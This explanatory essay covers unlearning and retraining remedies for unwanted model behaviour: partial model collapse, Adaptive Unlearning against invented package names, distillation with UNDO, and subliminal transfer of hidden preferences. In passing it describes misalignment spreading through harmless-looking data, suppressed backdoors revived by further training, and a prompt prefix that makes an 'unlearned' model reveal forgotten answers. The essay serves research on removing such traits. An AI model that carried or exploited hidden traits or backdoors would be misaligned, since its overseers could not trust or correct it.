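Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, turn the information loss of a self-training loop into a removal tool. Their method, partial model collapse, needs a list of questions whose answers the model should forget, but not the correct answers. It repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each forget question.
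2. A program compares each answer with the one the model gave before unlearning began, and picks the least similar.
3. The model trains on the chosen answers.
4. It also trains on questions and answers that it should retain.

The program measures the similarity between the original answer $y$ and a new answer $x$ by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The reward is $1 - \text{similarity}(x, y)$. Ferbach and colleagues analysed this kind of selection.

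The original answer can disappear within a few rounds. Suppose the model gives it with probability $p$, every other answer earns the full reward, and training copies the chosen answers perfectly. The original is then chosen only if all $n$ samples repeat it, so its probability falls from $p$ to $p^n$ in one round. With ten samples, an answer given 90% of the time falls to 35% after one round and 0.003% after two. An answer given 99.9% of the time takes four rounds to fall below 0.01%. If the model always gives the original answer, the samples contain no alternative to choose, and the method can't start.

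Real training is slower. Phi-1.5, a small language model, needed at least ten samples per question to stop producing any of its original answers, and with ten it did so in the eighth pass through the data. With fewer samples, it converged on answers that still overlapped with the originals.

Scholten and colleagues tested three models with up to 12 billion parameters on TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented people. They taught the models the whole set and then tried to remove a tenth of it. Partial model collapse gave a better balance between forgetting and retained knowledge than six other methods. They tried each of those six with 100 settings.

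Partial model collapse also left fewer traces of the forgotten answers. Scholten and colleagues drew 100 answers per question and looked at the one closest to the truth. A model trained to say "I don't know" seemed safe until they made it begin with "The answer is:", after which it often revealed the forgotten answer. Partial model collapse revealed little in either test. NPO made some correct answers so improbable that an attacker could find them by choosing the least likely option.

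The models were rewarded only for answers that differed from the original, so they often ended up giving false answers, gibberish or vague statements that no information was available. The Llama model typically learned to give empty answers to questions about the facts to be forgotten. General ability dipped when the models stopped giving the old answers and then mostly recovered, although Phi-1.5 ended at 68.9% on an easy science test, down from 76.2%. Scholten and colleagues leave resistance to relearning for future work. The models had also learned the TOFU facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts can be much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

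### Removing a habit instead of a fact

Partial model collapse did less well when another team used it to remove a learned behaviour. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) tried to stop coding models from recommending software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented package name. The team compared several methods, including their own, Adaptive Unlearning, on two DeepSeek coding models. The table gives the share of package names that were invented and the average score on four coding tests.

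| Method | 7B model: invented names | 7B model: coding | 16B model: invented names | 16B model: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| Partial model collapse | 11.8% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Adaptive Unlearning is a small self-training loop. The model answers programming questions, and a program checks whether each package the model names is in the official Python registry. Training makes real names more likely and invented ones less likely. It also includes a term for all the other tokens, because the model's coding ability deteriorated badly without one. The model then writes new answers, and rewords the questions when they stop producing invented names. On the smaller model, 12.1% of package names were still invented when training only reinforced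 real names, and 12.4% when it only suppressed invented ones.

The method works because a program can identify the exact tokens that are wrong. It might also work for needless code blocks, since markers usually show where a block begins and ends. Sycophancy would be unsuitable because it can run through a whole answer, and Spracklen and colleagues exclude such targets. Their evidence is also narrow. They tested the model on 40 reworded versions of the 20 training questions, which they had picked because the original model invented names when answering them.

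### Distilling into new weights

The methods so far all leave the developer with the old weights, altered to some degree. Distillation trains a student model to copy the old model's outputs, and the student need not start from the old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that knowledge merely hidden in the old model can be missing from the student, but only if the student doesn't start from the old weights.

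Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model served as an ideal target because it had never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same target, learned Korean about as slowly as the target did. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

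Matching outputs leaves this gap because the loss measures only outputs. Once the outputs match, the gradient vanishes, and any unused knowledge can stay in the old weights. A network with random weights starts without that knowledge.

A developer seldom has an ideal target, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Students with random starting weights again resisted relearning far better than their teachers, in some cases almost as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The quality of the teacher mattered. In *DUET* (2026), students that copied all the behaviour of a model damaged by gradient ascent inherited its loss of general knowledge and still forgot poorly.

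Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. In their method, UNDO, the student starts from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Raising $\alpha$ makes relearning harder but repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

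UNDO was less impressive at removing hazardous knowledge from a ready-made two-billion-parameter model. It made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### Why distillation can clean one trait and spread another

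In the owl experiments, training a student on a teacher's outputs passed on a trait that nobody could see in the data. Lee and colleagues found that this kind of training did not pass on unwanted skills. Two differences in set-up could explain the contrast. Their students that showed the least of the unwanted skill started from random weights, whereas the owl-trained students shared a base model with their teachers. Their teachers had also stopped showing the unwanted skill, whereas the owl teachers still strongly preferred owls.

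Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, provide evidence that a student can pick up a teacher's preference without starting from the same model, though the transfer is much weaker. They gave small Pythia models a preference for an animal, then trained students on number sequences those models wrote. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the models had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

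Students built on the same model as the teacher no longer had a consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, as in Lee and colleagues' distillation. With this training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

Much of this transfer was visible in the teacher's next-token probabilities. Words related to its favourite animal were among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were for the original model, even though the training text never mentioned the animal. Transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss. Almost none remained from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one, but some still occurred between copies of the same model.

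These results suggest that any student can learn what a teacher's probabilities still express, and that a student sharing the teacher's starting weights can learn more than that. Unlearning before distillation addresses the first problem, and starting the student from new weights addresses the second. None of these experiments tests both methods together on a hidden preference, because Lee and colleagues removed skills and knowledge, and Tang and colleagues used students that already had at least some pretraining.

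A self-training loop that restarts from the base model lacks the second protection. UNDO's damaged copy has a similar weakness when the damage setting $\alpha$ is low. In the hazardous-knowledge tests, Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and added no noise, so the student began with every weight at three quarters of its old value.

### Four options at generation ten

Suppose the developer finds at generation ten that the model adds needless code, and traces the habit to outputs that entered training at generation three. There are four remedies, and all of them require a better checker, because the habit can return if the checker still accepts needless code.

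| Option | Main cost | Records needed | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and retrain | One training run, or eight generations if the developer also replaces the later data | Every training example, with its generation and the model that wrote it; the base model | Hidden traces in outputs written after generation three |
| Roll back to generation two | Eight generations of lost progress | A checkpoint from each generation; the tasks and test prompts | Any tendency the model already had at generation two |
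| Unlearn in place | A short training run, plus relearning tests | Examples of the habit and of behaviour to keep | The habit itself, in a form that further training can revive |
| Distil | Up to most of the cost of pretraining | An unlearned teacher and a large amount of unlabelled text | Whatever the teacher still expresses |

Filtering and retraining takes little work if the developer removes the visible examples and trains the base model once on the rest. That may be enough for a visible habit such as needless code. But misalignment and some other traits can be passed on through harmless-looking data, so everything the affected models wrote is suspect. Filtering thoroughly then means starting again from $M_2$, cleaning the data for generation three, and generating the rest anew. This includes a rollback, so the two options take about as much work as each other when done properly. *Unlearning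 at Scale* (2025) proposes exact deletion by replaying training deterministically, which requires records of the training run as well as the data.

Rolling back is the most reliable choice when a clean checkpoint exists and the developer can repeat the work. If the habit persisted once it appeared, the developer can find the first affected model among ten in at most four tests by testing the middle generation and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. Storage needs are modest. At two bytes per parameter, ten checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model take about 140 gigabytes, and in a LoRA-based loop the developer can save just the added weights. After a rollback, the model can attempt the same problems again, but it shouldn't train on the old solutions.

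Unlearning in place suits a model that is already in use and needs a quick fix. It is a poor starting point for generation eleven, because further training can undo it, just as further training revived some suppressed backdoors. Distillation makes most sense for a developer who was going to train a smaller model anyway, or who has no clean checkpoint and doesn't know when the habit began. If each generation is a short fine-tuning run, distillation could take far more compute than repeating all ten.

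The first two options depend on an archive for tracing. This archive is separate from the training store and doesn't affect the model unless someone trains on it, so the developer can keep every output there without slowing the removal of any behaviour.

A training store can consist of accepted outputs alone, but a tracing archive should also include rejected ones, because a habit may show up among them before the checker first accepts it. The archive also needs the prompts, the checker's scores and version, and a record of which checkpoint produced each output and which models later trained on it. Without the record of later training, a developer can find the bad examples but not the model generations they affected.

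When the developer removes needless code from the training store, the archive should keep a copy, because the developer can use those examples for unlearning and for relearning tests. But if a person or a court has required the company to delete data, the company must delete the archived copy too.
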